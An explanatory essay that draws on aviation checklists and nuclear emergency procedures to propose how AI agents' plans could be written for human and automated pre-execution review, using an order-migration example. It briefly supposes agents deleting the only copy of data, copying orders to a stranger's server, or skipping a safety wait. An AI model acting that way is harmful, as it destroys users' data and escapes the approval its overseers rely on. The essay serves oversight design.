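# Writing AI plans as procedures: lessons from aviation checklists and nuclear operating procedures

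## Written procedures, AI plans and hazard review

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for doing a task, with the conditions under which each step applies. Airlines and nuclear plants depend on procedures so that a job comes out the same way whoever does it, and so that someone else can check beforehand how it will go. AI systems now write and carry out sequences of steps too, for jobs that range from booking a flight to bringing a faulty process plant back under control. Here, an AI plan is the set of steps an AI system proposes to take, written down before it takes them. Often a person has to approve the plan. Aviation and nuclear power have worked for about four decades on how to write instructions that people can follow and check, and some of what they learned may help the person approving an AI plan.

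### Procedures, checklists and emergency procedures

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines a procedure as a prescribed sequence of actions, decisions or both that serves a stated objective. Decisions matter because most real procedures contain branches, points where the next step depends on a condition. In *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a 2016 report to the FAA, Mauro, Barshi and colleagues say that every procedure should state five things: its purpose, when or under what conditions to carry it out, who does each step, how to do it in detail, and how to confirm that it worked. The FAA's guidance lists the same five as a minimum.

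A checklist is a short list that people use either to carry out critical items or to confirm that they have done them. With a do-list, one pilot reads an item and the other does it and announces the result. With the challenge-and-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, in a practised sequence called a flow, then use the list to check their work. One pilot reads an item aloud, both look at the control or instrument, and the other calls out its actual state. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, point out that this method gives the crew two chances to get each item right, once in the flow and once in the check. A do-list gives them only one, so they can easily fail to notice if they skip an item after an interruption.

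The do-list is still useful for procedures that pilots rarely perform. Pilots repeat the normal flows several times a day and can do them from memory, so a normal checklist can leave out most of the actions. They can't rely on memory in a rare emergency. Mauro and colleagues note that crews often work through abnormal and emergency procedures by reading each step and then doing it, in which case the list must contain every action.

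The nuclear counterpart is the emergency operating procedure (EOP), which control-room operators follow when a plant has passed its protection limits. These are the values of variables such as pressure and temperature at which automatic systems shut the reactor down. An EOP is more like a do-list than a pilot's normal checklist, because most operators will have faced the situation only in a simulator.

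### How aviation came to study its checklists

On August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Pilots extend these panels on the back and front edges of the wings to give the aircraft enough lift at takeoff speed. The plane hit a light pole beyond the runway and broke up, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps. An automatic warning should also have sounded, but the system had no electrical power, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

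The airline required the captain to call for each checklist and the first officer to ask about it if the call was late. On the cockpit recording, the captain never calls for the taxi checklist and the first officer never asks about it. Controllers had changed the runway, so the first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was too heavy for the new one, and the captain missed a turn. By the time the two pilots had dealt with this, the aircraft had passed the part of the airport where Northwest crews normally started the checklist.

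From May 1985, the flaps item was on both the taxi checklist and the one used just before takeoff. The airline meant the duplication to be temporary, and in December 1986, with the FAA's approval, it deleted the item from the later list. On the night of the accident, the crew properly completed three of the four items on that later list. The NTSB did not name the deletion in its probable cause, but it seems quite possible that the crew would have caught the error if the flaps item had still been there.

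At the public hearing, Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami, testified that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist. (Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and instructions.) A NASA psychologist told the board that he knew of none either. The handbooks in Wiener's library contained little beyond advice that the type should be visible and the list easy to handle.

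Two other crashes within the same 15 months also involved checklists. An Air New Orleans commuter plane took off without full power, and Delta Flight 1141 left Dallas in 1988 without flaps or slats, as Flight 255 had. The NTSB asked the FAA to set up research on how to present a checklist, and Wiener and Asaf Degani studied the subject under a NASA contract. They rode in the cockpit with 42 crews on 72 flights and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They had started with how the paper list reads, but came to think that the problem lay more in the ideas behind a list's design and in the social pressures that led pilots to rush it or skip it.

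An FAA inspector had to approve each large airline's checklists, but the FAA had no internal criteria for their design, so inspectors relied on their own judgment. One airline's Boeing 757 checklists had 50 items from engine start to takeoff, while another's had 13.

### Three Mile Island and the rules for emergency procedures

The nuclear industry had guidance on writing procedures earlier, and its regulator was involved from the start. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through an open valve, and part of the core melted. A light on the panel had led operators to believe the valve was shut. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with an action plan. According to *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues, 1981), the plan called for emergency procedures that followed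 good human-factors practice and covered the more likely, less severe emergencies that earlier procedures had neglected. The NRC had commissioned that study, and in the same month it published another, *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981), which drew on a review of typical faults in the procedures that plants were then using.

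The NRC issued its guidelines for EOPs in August 1982, and recommended that each plant have a writer's guide, an organisation's own rules for wording and laying out its procedures. The new procedures were to direct operators to maintain a few vital safety functions, whatever had caused the problem. That December, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the commission required every plant to submit a "Procedures Generation Package", and in 1984 it began to audit a selection of the resulting EOPs. It also wrote instructions for its own staff, *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages*. By the mid-1980s, nuclear power therefore had rules for both writing and reviewing procedures, though reviewers spent much of their effort on how a plant produced its procedures and checked only a selection of the finished ones.

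### AI agents and the approval of their plans

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes the usual design as a model, a set of tools and a loop. In each pass through the loop, the model receives the current state, picks a tool and its inputs, and gets back a result. The tools can delete files, send requests over a network or move machinery, so mistakes can have consequences outside the conversation.

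An agent that works purely in this loop never produces a plan, so a person can approve at most its next action. A plan-then-execute agent writes out all its steps first, then turns them into tool actions one by one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with such an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments, in a simulated environment. Users could edit the steps during planning and correct actions during execution. The researchers argue that a plan at the outset gives users an overall view of what the agent will do, but they also found that plausible plans could mislead people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

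The person approving a plan can accept, change or refuse it before execution begins, but has no results to judge it by, and so can only guard against hazards that a reader could find in the text. Good prose does not help with this and may do harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a plan can be fluent and coherent and still break a safety rule.

Software can also approve plans. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes agents that write recovery plans for process plants, and software that tests each plan against the plant's operating limits and interlocks (devices that block dangerous combinations of actions) before execution. If no plan passes, the system goes to a safe fallback. Such software needs steps in a form it can test, but according to the survey, translating ordinary language into formal terms introduces errors. A plan that names one action, one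 object and one value per step should leave less to translate.

### Hazard review and the two readers of a procedure

A hazard review is a systematic search of a sequence of steps, made before anyone carries them out, for ways they could cause harm. The reviewer applies guide words such as "omitted", "too early" or "wrong object" to each step in turn. If the step "extend the flaps to the takeoff setting" is omitted, the aircraft may fail to climb, so the reviewer asks what would catch the omission. For Flight 255, the safeguards after December 1986 were one line on one checklist and a warning horn. The search is systematic because nobody chooses which questions to ask. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses an LLM to do the analysis. Ordinary code creates one slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the LLM must fill each slot with a hazard or a reason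 why none applies. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses a coarser grid of 12 cells for commands to robots, combining three levels of analysis (task, environment and user) with four categories of hazard.

A procedure has two readers, the performer and the reviewer. The performer carries out the steps, often under time pressure, and needs to find the next one, understand it at once and not lose the place. The reviewer reads the whole sequence beforehand, at a desk, and needs to know what each step acts on, what it assumes and what happens if it goes wrong.

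Most of the research aimed to help the people who carry out procedures. Mauro and colleagues report that new procedures cut airline pilots' observed errors by 84% in one carefully evaluated case. That figure doesn't measure whether an inspector would find a dangerous step more easily in the new version. The needs of these users and of reviewers sometimes conflict. A 13-item checklist suits a trained crew because it leaves out what they already know, but a reviewer without that training may need the missing part. A do-list or full procedure therefore looks like a better model for an AI plan than a pilot's normal checklist. Other advice, such as that on type size and line spacing, helps a pilot in a dim cockpit but hardly matters to an agent.

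There is some support for using the procedure format in review. Degani and Wiener count quality control by managers and regulators among the purposes of a checklist. Mauro and colleagues tell designers to enter a draft procedure in a table, with one step per row and a column for potential errors. They note that listing every item in the preflight flow separately allows a precise analysis, whereas a single row reading "perform preflight flow" allows only a rough one. Reviewing an AI plan would be very similar work. But Mauro and colleagues are giving advice as experienced practitioners, and they report no experiment in which finer steps led reviewers to find more hazards.

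Another difference is that an airline procedure is reviewed once and then used on thousands of flights, while an AI plan may run only once. *ARGOS* (2026) similarly notes that the usual hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, whereas a robot that takes open-ended instructions puts together new behaviour for each one. If every plan needs its own review, a long review can't be justified by years of later use.

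### What "feasible" would mean

The share of a plan's hazards that the reviewer finds and the time the reviewer takes to decide on the plan both seem to matter. Researchers can measure the first by planting known hazards in plans. They should count serious hazards separately, since ten trivial findings do not make up for a missed fatal one. The review time depends on the number of questions. Applying seven guide words to each step of a 20-step plan produces 140 questions, which take 35 minutes at 15 seconds each. That is reasonable for work on a reactor but far too long for a restaurant booking.

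Reviewers also raise false alarms when they flag safe steps or reject safe plans. Because most steps are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one step in a hundred is hazardous, and that a reviewer catches 90% of hazardous steps and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 steps, the reviewer flags 9 hazardous steps and about 50 safe ones, so roughly five flags in six are false. People tend to stop reading warnings that are usually false.

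Each of these measures means little alone, because a reviewer who refuses every plan lets no hazard through, and one who approves every plan is quick and never raises a false alarm. The fair comparison is with the same plan in ordinary prose, as an agent might otherwise present it. The procedure format helps if reviewers given the same amount of time find more of the serious hazards without rejecting more of the safe plans, and if that time is short enough that people will keep doing the review.

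## What must be true before a plan or step begins

A precondition is a fact that must be true before a procedure or step may begin. For example, the fuel truck must be disconnected before anyone pushes an aircraft back from the gate. Preconditions matter to a reviewer because the same step can be safe in one situation and disastrous in another, and the step's wording doesn't show which situation the writer had in mind.

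### Entry conditions and prerequisites

An EOP opens with its entry conditions, the readings or events that require operators to start using it. In a boiling-water reactor, operators typically enter the procedure for controlling the reactor vessel when the vessel's water level is low enough, or its pressure high enough, to trigger an automatic shutdown. They can read both values off instruments without knowing what has gone wrong. When operators must diagnose the problem to choose a procedure, a wrong diagnosis leads them to the wrong one.

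The Point Lepreau nuclear station in Canada has used both kinds of entry condition. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes one track for upsets whose cause the operators recognise and have a procedure for. Another track covers upsets in which critical safety parameters are outside defined values. The NRC calls procedures for less serious trouble off-normal procedures. Operators use them when an alarm or their own observation reveals a condition that could become an emergency if uncorrected.

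Operators must start a procedure when its entry conditions are met, whether or not they are ready. Planned work can wait, so its procedures can also list prerequisites, which must be met before the work starts. The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, gave prerequisites their own section in its 1992 *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (DOE-STD-1029-92). The section covers planning, documents, tools, field preparations and approvals. For replacing a pump seal, a writer might list a time agreed with the control room, the current drawing, a calibrated torque wrench, a drained pump and the shift supervisor's permission.

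Under the guide, workers must get permission before they touch any equipment. Even preparatory work such as draining a pump changes the plant, so a supervisor can only prevent it if told beforehand. An AI agent likewise needs permission before it stops a service or moves files, even as preparation.

The department cancelled the guide in July 2015. According to EFCOG, a group of contractors that run the department's sites, the department replaced it with two documents from the Procedure Professionals Association. AP-907-001 describes the process for producing procedures, and AP-907-005 is a manual for writing them. The association's experts come from commercial nuclear power, the department and similar businesses. *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, a later guide by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte from the department's Sandia National Laboratories, lists common error traps for writers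 to avoid.

Similar headings appear in unrelated fields. Virginia Tech's template for operating procedures has a prerequisites section that covers tools, documents and certifications. *Writing Procedures*, a style guide from the server software company Chef, puts required permissions and access before the steps, and has writers consider whether users should back up their data first. These headings would probably be useful reminders for an AI planner, though this is a guess based on how often they recur.

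### A fuel check at the wrong time

A crew can begin a flight without meeting a precondition even when it is on their checklist. Degani and Wiener quote a case from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and others. Before leaving Denver, a crew going through the preflight checklist noted that nobody had fuelled the aircraft yet, so they postponed that item and continued with the list. About ten minutes after takeoff, the second officer noticed that the aircraft had never been fuelled, and the crew returned to Denver for fuel.

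The crew's first check was correct, but too early to be much use. The person who reported the incident estimated that on about 75% of the company's Denver departures, the fuel was not yet on board when the crew finished the preflight checklist. On those flights, the crew had to leave the fuel item open and remember to return to it without any reminder from the paper list.

Degani and Wiener argue that a checklist should follow the order of events around the aircraft. For instance, ground staff close the cargo doors just before engine start, so checking the doors during preflight makes no sense. A crew also cannot usefully check hydraulic pressure before turning on the pumps.

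Moving the fuel item later would help, but it wouldn't prevent every missed fuel check. In another report, the crew stopped partway through the engine-start checklist to wait for fuel, then missed the only fuel item on any of their checklists. The pilot glanced at the gauges while taxiing, thought they looked "about right", and realised the mistake only at cruising altitude. Some airlines require pilots to call "hold" and name the item when they interrupt a checklist, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they rarely did. Making the required fuel quantity a precondition of taxiing would be safer, because the aircraft would stay at the gate until the fuel item was complete.

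A crew can also start a whole checklist at the wrong time. In 1983, a knob came off the autopilot of a Republic Airlines jet during takeoff, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist out of its normal order. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, started the list, paused to handle the flaps and a radio call, and then resumed it. Both engines later stopped at 35,000 feet. The main tanks were empty, but the centre tank still held enough fuel to finish the flight. The first officer thought afterwards that the centre tank's pumps might have been off. The engines restarted during the emergency descent, after the crew switched on all the pumps.

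Other research suggests that such lapses are not isolated. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found that 75 of 1,299 randomly sampled reports to the same system described memory failures by pilots, and one of the four themes was the absence of a cue. Voluntary reports can't show how often pilots forget, but accident investigations also point to missed steps. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, Dismukes counts 27 major US airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that the NTSB blamed at least partly on the crew. In five of them, the unintentional omission of a routine step was pivotal.

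### Preconditions and effects in automated planning

In automated planning, a branch of computer science, programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner whose method of describing actions is still in use. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation from 1998, builds on that method.

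In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. An action may run only in a state that contains all its preconditions. Running it removes the facts on its delete list from the state, then adds the facts on its add list. A sequence of actions is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it begins and the goal holds at the end.

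Suppose an AI agent proposes to move an online shop's orders to a new server. At the start, the shop uses the old server, which holds all the orders, and the new server has room for them. The goal is for the new server to hold all the orders, the old server to be empty, and the shop to use the new server.

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the orders to the new server | Old server holds all orders; new server has room | New server holds all orders | Nothing |
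| 2. Switch the shop to the new server | New server holds all orders; shop uses old server | Shop uses new server | Shop uses old server |
| 3. Delete the orders on the old server | New server holds all orders; shop uses new server | Old server is empty | Old server holds all orders |

Both preconditions of step 1 are among the starting facts. The copy puts all the orders on the new server, and the shop still uses the old one, so step 2 can begin. After the switch, both preconditions of step 3 hold, and after the deletion so does the goal. The plan is therefore valid. If the agent swapped steps 2 and 3, it would be deleting the orders while the shop still used the old server, and the check would fail there. In PDDL, step 3 looks like this:

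```
(:action delete-old-orders
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (all-orders-on-new) (shop-uses-new))
  :effect (and (old-empty) (not (all-orders-on-old))))
```

A reviewer can check each precondition without working out every state, by asking which earlier step or observation establishes it and whether anything can undo it before the step that needs it. Earlier steps establish three of the plan's six preconditions. Step 1 puts the orders on the new server, which steps 2 and 3 both need, and step 2 switches the shop over, which step 3 needs. The other three must already be true when the plan starts, so the plan should name an observation for each, such as a disk report and the time the agent read it.

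To check that a fact will still be true when a step needs it, the reviewer looks only at the steps between that step and the one that establishes the fact. Step 2 comes between the copy and the deletion, but it doesn't change the copied orders. Suppose the agent adds a step after the switch that reinstalls the new server's operating system and wipes its disk. The new server would no longer hold the orders, so step 3 would destroy the only remaining copy. The same reinstallation would have done no harm before step 1. Planning researchers call the connection between an establishing step and the step that relies on it a causal link, and they call a step that could break it a threat. A person can check a short plan for threats by hand, and software can prove whether a long plan is free of them.

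PDDL also separates the descriptions of actions from the starting state and goal of each job. An engineer who knows the servers could review the description of "delete orders" once, and agents could then use it in many plans. This would reduce the review work per plan, even if each plan runs only once. Using the reviewed description would also stop an agent from leaving out a precondition that its plan doesn't meet.

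A valid plan can still be unsafe. For example, an agent could follow a valid plan and copy the orders to a stranger's server, unless the copying step has a precondition that the company owns the destination server.

### Missing effects, stale facts and unknown preconditions

STRIPS assumes that a fact stays true unless an action lists it as deleted. This keeps the lists short, since nobody has to write down that copying the orders leaves the shop's prices unchanged. But the check misses any effect that nobody listed. If switching the shop over also runs a set-up script that empties the order database, a reviewer who relies on the table will still approve the plan, and the agent will then delete the originals.

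Facts can also change for reasons outside the plan. Orders that customers place between the copy and the switch go only to the old server, where step 3 deletes them. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a fact is true when the program checks it but false by the time the program relies on it.

Degani and Wiener report a similar problem on a three-engine airliner that flew from Newark to Chicago and was due to fly straight back. In Newark, the crew had checked that the engines' fuel levers were set to cut-off. In Chicago, mechanics worked on the aircraft until 15 minutes before departure and left all three levers in idle. The crew then used a shorter checklist for intermediate stops, which did not include the levers. During engine start, the temperature in one engine rose to about the maximum allowed before the pilot worked out what had happened.

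One remedy is to check again just before use. Degani and Wiener recommend this for a very few critical items that depend on changing data, such as the flaps, whose correct setting can change with the runway. They would still have the crew set and check the flaps early, because crews near the runway are busy and have little time to correct a mistake. The crew would then check the flaps again before takeoff. Northwest had removed a second check of this kind before Flight 255 crashed.

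Even after a second check, the fact can change before the agent acts, so it is sometimes better to prevent the change. Maintenance workers do this when they padlock a valve or circuit breaker before starting work. The agent could pause new orders before the copy and resume them after the switch. "Orders are paused" then becomes a precondition of both the copy and the switch, and the reviewer can ask what might restart the orders too soon.

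People can also miss a precondition that a procedure clearly states more than once. NASA (2010) describes the loss of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005, after maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressurisation on manual. The airline's procedures required the crew to set it to automatic. The pilots missed the setting during preflight work and again on two checklists, then passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died. Someone reviewing the written procedures would probably have found nothing missing. For the same study, an observer on 60 ordinary airline flights recorded 194 deviations from prescribed checklist use, although the researchers thought that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so.

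Preconditions that the planner didn't know about are the hardest to review. The short checklist in Chicago was safe only if nobody had moved the controls since the last full check, but it had no item for confirming this. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the general difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars, for example, and the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and so on. Planners therefore have to list only the conditions whose failure seems likely enough or serious enough to matter.

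In the server example, the company's accounting program might still read the old server every night. A reviewer could check all six preconditions without discovering this, but the head of accounts would know. The people who give approvals may know of conditions missing from the plan, which is another reason to get their approval before changing anything.

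## How action steps are worded, ordered and marked off

A plan can list every precondition correctly and still leave the reviewer unsure what a step will do. For example, "Tidy up the old server" could mean closing a few programs or erasing a disk. Nuclear procedure writers had the same problem with steps for valves and pumps, and most of their rules for wording action steps are meant to ensure that each step can be read only one way.

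### Verb, object and supporting detail

The Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) tells writers to phrase every action step as a command. The step starts with a verb, names the object, and then adds whatever detail the worker needs, as in "Label the actuator disposal can with Identification Tag Form 45". Workers may have to follow procedures under difficult and sometimes very stressful conditions, so the guide calls for a form they can grasp at once. It also excludes "shall" and "should" from action steps. Unlike "Shut the valve", "The valve should be shut" could be read as a remark about how the valve ought to look instead of an order.

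Many emergency procedures of the time did not meet this standard. Fuchs and colleagues reviewed the procedures of nine nuclear plants and found that five plants had actions not written as commands for particular controls. Four plants had procedures that left out control positions or instrument values. One step read "Maintain adequate pressurizer pressure." (The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water at high pressure so that it doesn't boil.) In the corrected version, the operator sets two pressure controllers, PIC-123 and PIC-234, to manual mode and adjusts their set points to 456 pounds per square inch. The researchers made up these names and values as an illustration.

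The original step leaves the operator to decide what pressure is adequate and which controls to use. It is also hard to review, since nobody would object to adequate pressure. With the corrected step, a reviewer can ask whether 456 is the right value, what happens if the operator changes only one of the controllers, and what manual mode switches off.

The correction loses the purpose of the step, because setting a controller once is not the same as maintaining a pressure. The Department of Energy solves this by stating the purpose in the main step and giving the details in lettered substeps below it.

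### Fixed verbs, exact names and values

The department's guide defines about 165 verbs and recommends that each site draw up its own list. "Check" means to compare something with a requirement without touching the equipment, while "ensure" means to confirm a condition and, if necessary, bring it about. This distinction lets a reviewer spend less time on steps that change nothing. The guide is inconsistent about "verify", which the verb list defines as confirming that something has happened or is the case, while the glossary also requires the worker to correct anything that is wrong.

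Familiar verbs can mislead people outside the trade. One plant's procedure told operators to "secure" the feedwater flow to a faulty steam generator. A newcomer could easily take this to mean that the water should keep flowing, but Fuchs and colleagues rewrote it as "stop". The department's list defines "secure" as "Fasten or make safe", which would not resolve the ambiguity.

*A Study of Potential Sources of Linguistic Ambiguity in Written Work Instructions* (Matzen, 2009) describes a small experiment at Sandia that began by identifying which verbs recommended in the manuals of the department and BWXT, a nuclear contractor, have numerous meanings. A recommended verb can therefore still be unclear. Matzen's *Recommendations for reducing ambiguity in written procedures* advises gathering empirical data to improve lists of recommended verbs.

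An AI agent's tools are a natural source of verbs for its plans. If "delete" always refers to one tool, with one reviewed description of its preconditions and effects, the reviewer doesn't have to guess what it means. A word such as "archive" is riskier because it could mean copying files, moving them, or compressing them and discarding the originals.

The meaning of even a well-defined verb depends on its object. Closing a switch lets electricity flow, while closing a valve stops the flow of a fluid. The Department of Energy wants both the name and the number of each piece of equipment, as in "Open both Vessel Vent valves {GH-32-1 and GH-32-2}". The name makes the step easier to understand, and the number identifies the exact valve. At five of the six plants that Fuchs and colleagues visited, the names in the procedures did not always match the labels on the panels. An agent's plan needs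 the same precision about servers, accounts and files. If a company has two old servers, the agent and the reviewer both have to guess which one "the old server" means.

Adverbs such as "slowly" also leave the reader to guess, so the guide prefers "Drain the tank at 10 gallons/minute". The writer should give an acceptable range as its two ends, such as 75 to 85 degrees, because with "80 ± 5" the worker has to calculate them. The units and precision should match the instrument. A computer can read either form of a range equally well, but an AI plan still needs to state the limits. If it says only "about 80", a reviewer can't judge whether a temperature of 84 would be a hazard.

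### Hidden actions

A step should not contain a second action that a reader might miss. The department's guide allows several verbs in one step if they share an object, as in "Sign, date, and transmit completed form to Records Management". This is harmless for a form, but the same rule would allow "Copy, check and delete the order database". If the agent skipped only the check, it could delete the database without a good copy. A reviewer who asks only what happens if the whole step is omitted may miss this danger, because the database would then stay where it was. An AI plan should probably be stricter and give each verb its own step, unless a single tool call performs all the actions.

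Writers can also misplace actions in cautions and notes. In the department's terms, a warning describes a hazard to people, a caution describes a hazard to equipment, and a note gives supplementary information. None of them should contain an action. People read notes as background, and a note has no step number or box to tick, so they can miss the action or lose track of whether they have done it. A reviewer who checks only the numbered steps would miss it too. In the guide's example, a note describes how fluid "is collected" from a test hose into a measuring cylinder. The corrected version makes this a numbered step that begins with "Collect".

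All nine plants in the study by Fuchs and colleagues had commands in their cautions or notes. One note had an instruction to "take action" to increase heat removal from the reactor if the current in some pump motors was low or falling, but it did not specify which action. All nine plants also had cautions that did not come immediately before the step they applied to. Keeping commands out of cautions is hard, even for the researchers. They corrected one misplaced caution by writing a new one just before the right step, but the new caution orders the operator not to start until an alarm sounds, and to jump to another step if it does not.

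An agent moving an online shop's orders might write a line that breaks nearly all of these rules:

> Note: once the copy looks fine, the old database should be cleaned up and the team informed.

A better version would be:

> Precondition: database "orders" on server shop-new-1 holds 48,210 orders, the same number as on shop-old-1.
>
> 7. Delete database "orders" from server shop-old-1.
>
> 8. Send the deletion log to the head of accounts.

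The second version is longer, but a reviewer can quickly see that step 7 destroys data, and can ask whether matching order counts are enough to show that the copy is good.

Fuchs and colleagues cite an Air Force project as evidence for rules of this kind. A researcher named Inaba found in that project that such rules could reduce maintenance errors to nearly zero. The project's rules covered sentence length, names, verbs and layout all at once, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them contributes. It also concerns people who carry out procedures, not those who review them.

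### The length and order of a checklist

Much of the advice on how to arrange a checklist comes from a study by Degani and Wiener, who observed 42 crews on 72 flights totalling about 140 hours. All the flights were in Boeing 737s and 757s at one US airline, and the crews did not know exactly what the observers were looking for. Degani and Wiener also read accident and incident reports, but did not analyse them statistically, partly because voluntary reports may be biased. They based the study's 16 guidelines on their own judgment and did not test one arrangement against another.

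One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff, and on some older aircraft the list before engine start alone had as many as 76. Crews tended to take shortcuts with long lists. They did items as they read them out, when they should have finished the set-up first and used the list to check it, so they lost the second chance to catch a mistake. Some pilots read out several items at once and got back a string of replies. Operators at nuclear plants had a similar habit of doing several steps and then ticking them all off together.

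Degani and Wiener advise splitting a long list into groups that match the aircraft's systems, such as hydraulics or electrics, with a visible gap between groups. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but a group can count as one item if its members belong together. However, crews may still skip a short list. Two of the six 757 crews that Degani watched skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg, and Degani and Wiener think the list was so short that pilots were tempted to rely on memory.

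They also recommend putting the most critical items first. A captain usually calls for a checklist at a quiet moment, so an interruption is least likely at the first item and becomes more likely with time. On Delta Flight 1141, which left Dallas without flaps or slats, the flaps item came near the end of the taxi checklist, after the crew had started an engine left off to save fuel. The crew thought they were fourth in line for takeoff, but they were cleared onto the runway within 15 seconds of beginning the engine start and hurried through the remaining items. The first officer gave the reply the checklist called for less than a second after the question about the flaps, which left little time to look at them.

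Part of the problem at Dallas was that there was too little time between the checklist and the takeoff. Degani and Wiener want crews to finish the taxi checklist as near the gate and as far from the runways as possible, so that they have time to correct a mistake and aren't distracted by the checklist when they should be looking outside. In one incident report, a captain and copilot were so busy with their checklist that they mistook an active runway for a taxiway. The captain braked just short of it, and moments later another aircraft passed on its takeoff roll.

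Landing checklists can cause the same problem. One airline did not count its list as complete until the flaps were fully down, sometimes only 500 feet above the height at which the crew must decide whether to land. Another let crews finish the list when the first stage of the flaps came out. Its list therefore did not check the final flap position, but the authors thought this was a good trade-off because pilots can feel whether the flaps are working as the aircraft slows and descends, and a search of six years of incident reports found no crew that had landed without flaps.

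Settings can change after an early check, so crews check the flaps again before takeoff. Degani and Wiener recommend repeating only one or two such items, because too much repetition could make crews less careful with the whole list.

The authors warn that some of their guidelines may conflict. They want the most critical item to come first, but they also want the items to follow the layout of the cockpit, so that the pilot's eyes and hands move steadily across the panels, and to match the order of outside events such as fuelling. The most critical item may be on the last panel or depend on something that happens late. In most such cases, they would still put it first.

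That advice is about checks, but many steps in an AI plan are actions that can do damage, so it does not carry over directly. It makes sense to check early that a backup exists, but to delete the originals as late as possible. Slack is useful for both. If the agent waits a day between switching the shop to the new server and deleting the old orders, someone has time to notice that the accounting program has stopped working. The wait does little harm, but an agent that tries to finish quickly may skip it unless the plan lists it as a step.

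### Keeping the place

Place-keeping is marking which steps are done, so that none is missed after an interruption. A paper card doesn't do this by itself. On a 1983 Republic Airlines flight that lost both engines, the captain called for the climb checklist early. The first officer sensibly planned to stop just before the hydraulic pumps and wait for the order to retract the flaps and slats. But the order came sooner than he expected, when he had just completed the ignition item, and a radio call to change frequency followed.

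The pilot who was not flying did this checklist alone, so nobody else was following the items. When he resumed the list, he had to remember where he had stopped, and he may have missed the pumps for the centre fuel tank.

Degani and Wiener describe the reader's place in a list as a pointer in working memory, which almost any other activity can displace. Pilots found their own ways to keep their place. Many slid a thumb down the card, though the lines were often too close together to mark one exactly this way. Some wrote the interrupted item on a pad or marked the card with a grease pencil. At one airline, several pilots pulled out the 737's retractable compass to remind themselves that they were still waiting for fuel. Another airline required crews to restart the list after any interruption, which is reasonable only for a short list.

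Crews can also lose track of whether they have finished a checklist. One crew, rushed by a late arrival in Chicago, let the ground staff push the aircraft back before finishing the engine-start checklist. The crew noticed only when a mechanic had trouble disconnecting the tow bar because a hydraulic system was still under pressure. One recommendation is to make "checklist complete" the last printed item, so that the crew has to say it.

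The Department of Energy's guide calls for a box beside each step, near the right-hand margin. Boxes are especially useful when workers may do steps in any order, because they then can't tell from the last completed step which others remain. If the procedure offers two acceptable actions, workers tick only the box for the one they took.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out to help analysts put numbers on errors of this kind. According to Degani and Wiener, who cite the 1983 edition, it puts the chance of omitting an item at 0.01 if the checklist has no provision for ticking items off, and at 0.003 if it has one. For a list of 20 items, if each omission is independent of the others, the chance of omitting at least one is:

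- without check-off: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%
- with check-off: 1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.06, or 6%

For the 76-item list before engine start, the same calculation gives 53% and 20%. It assumes that omissions are independent, which is doubtful because one interruption can make a person skip several items in a row. Omissions would then cluster on fewer occasions, and the chance of at least one would be lower. But Swain and Guttmann thought that people may be more likely to overlook any given item as a list gets longer, which would make 53% and 20% too low.

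These estimates are for people, not AI models. An ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line doesn't lose its place when a message arrives. A language model that rereads the conversation and chooses its next action might skip a step, and developers would have to measure how often. It seems safer to have ordinary code track which steps are complete and give the model only the next step.

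### Checklists that sense whether an item is done

By 1990, some cockpits had electronic checklists. Degani and Wiener describe an experiment in which Rouse and Rouse (1980) displayed a checklist on a screen and dimmed each completed item. People made fewer errors and finished sooner than with paper. In a 1982 experiment, the computer also sensed the state of the aircraft. People again made fewer errors but were slower than with paper. The researchers blamed the slowness on the keyboard and lack of training.

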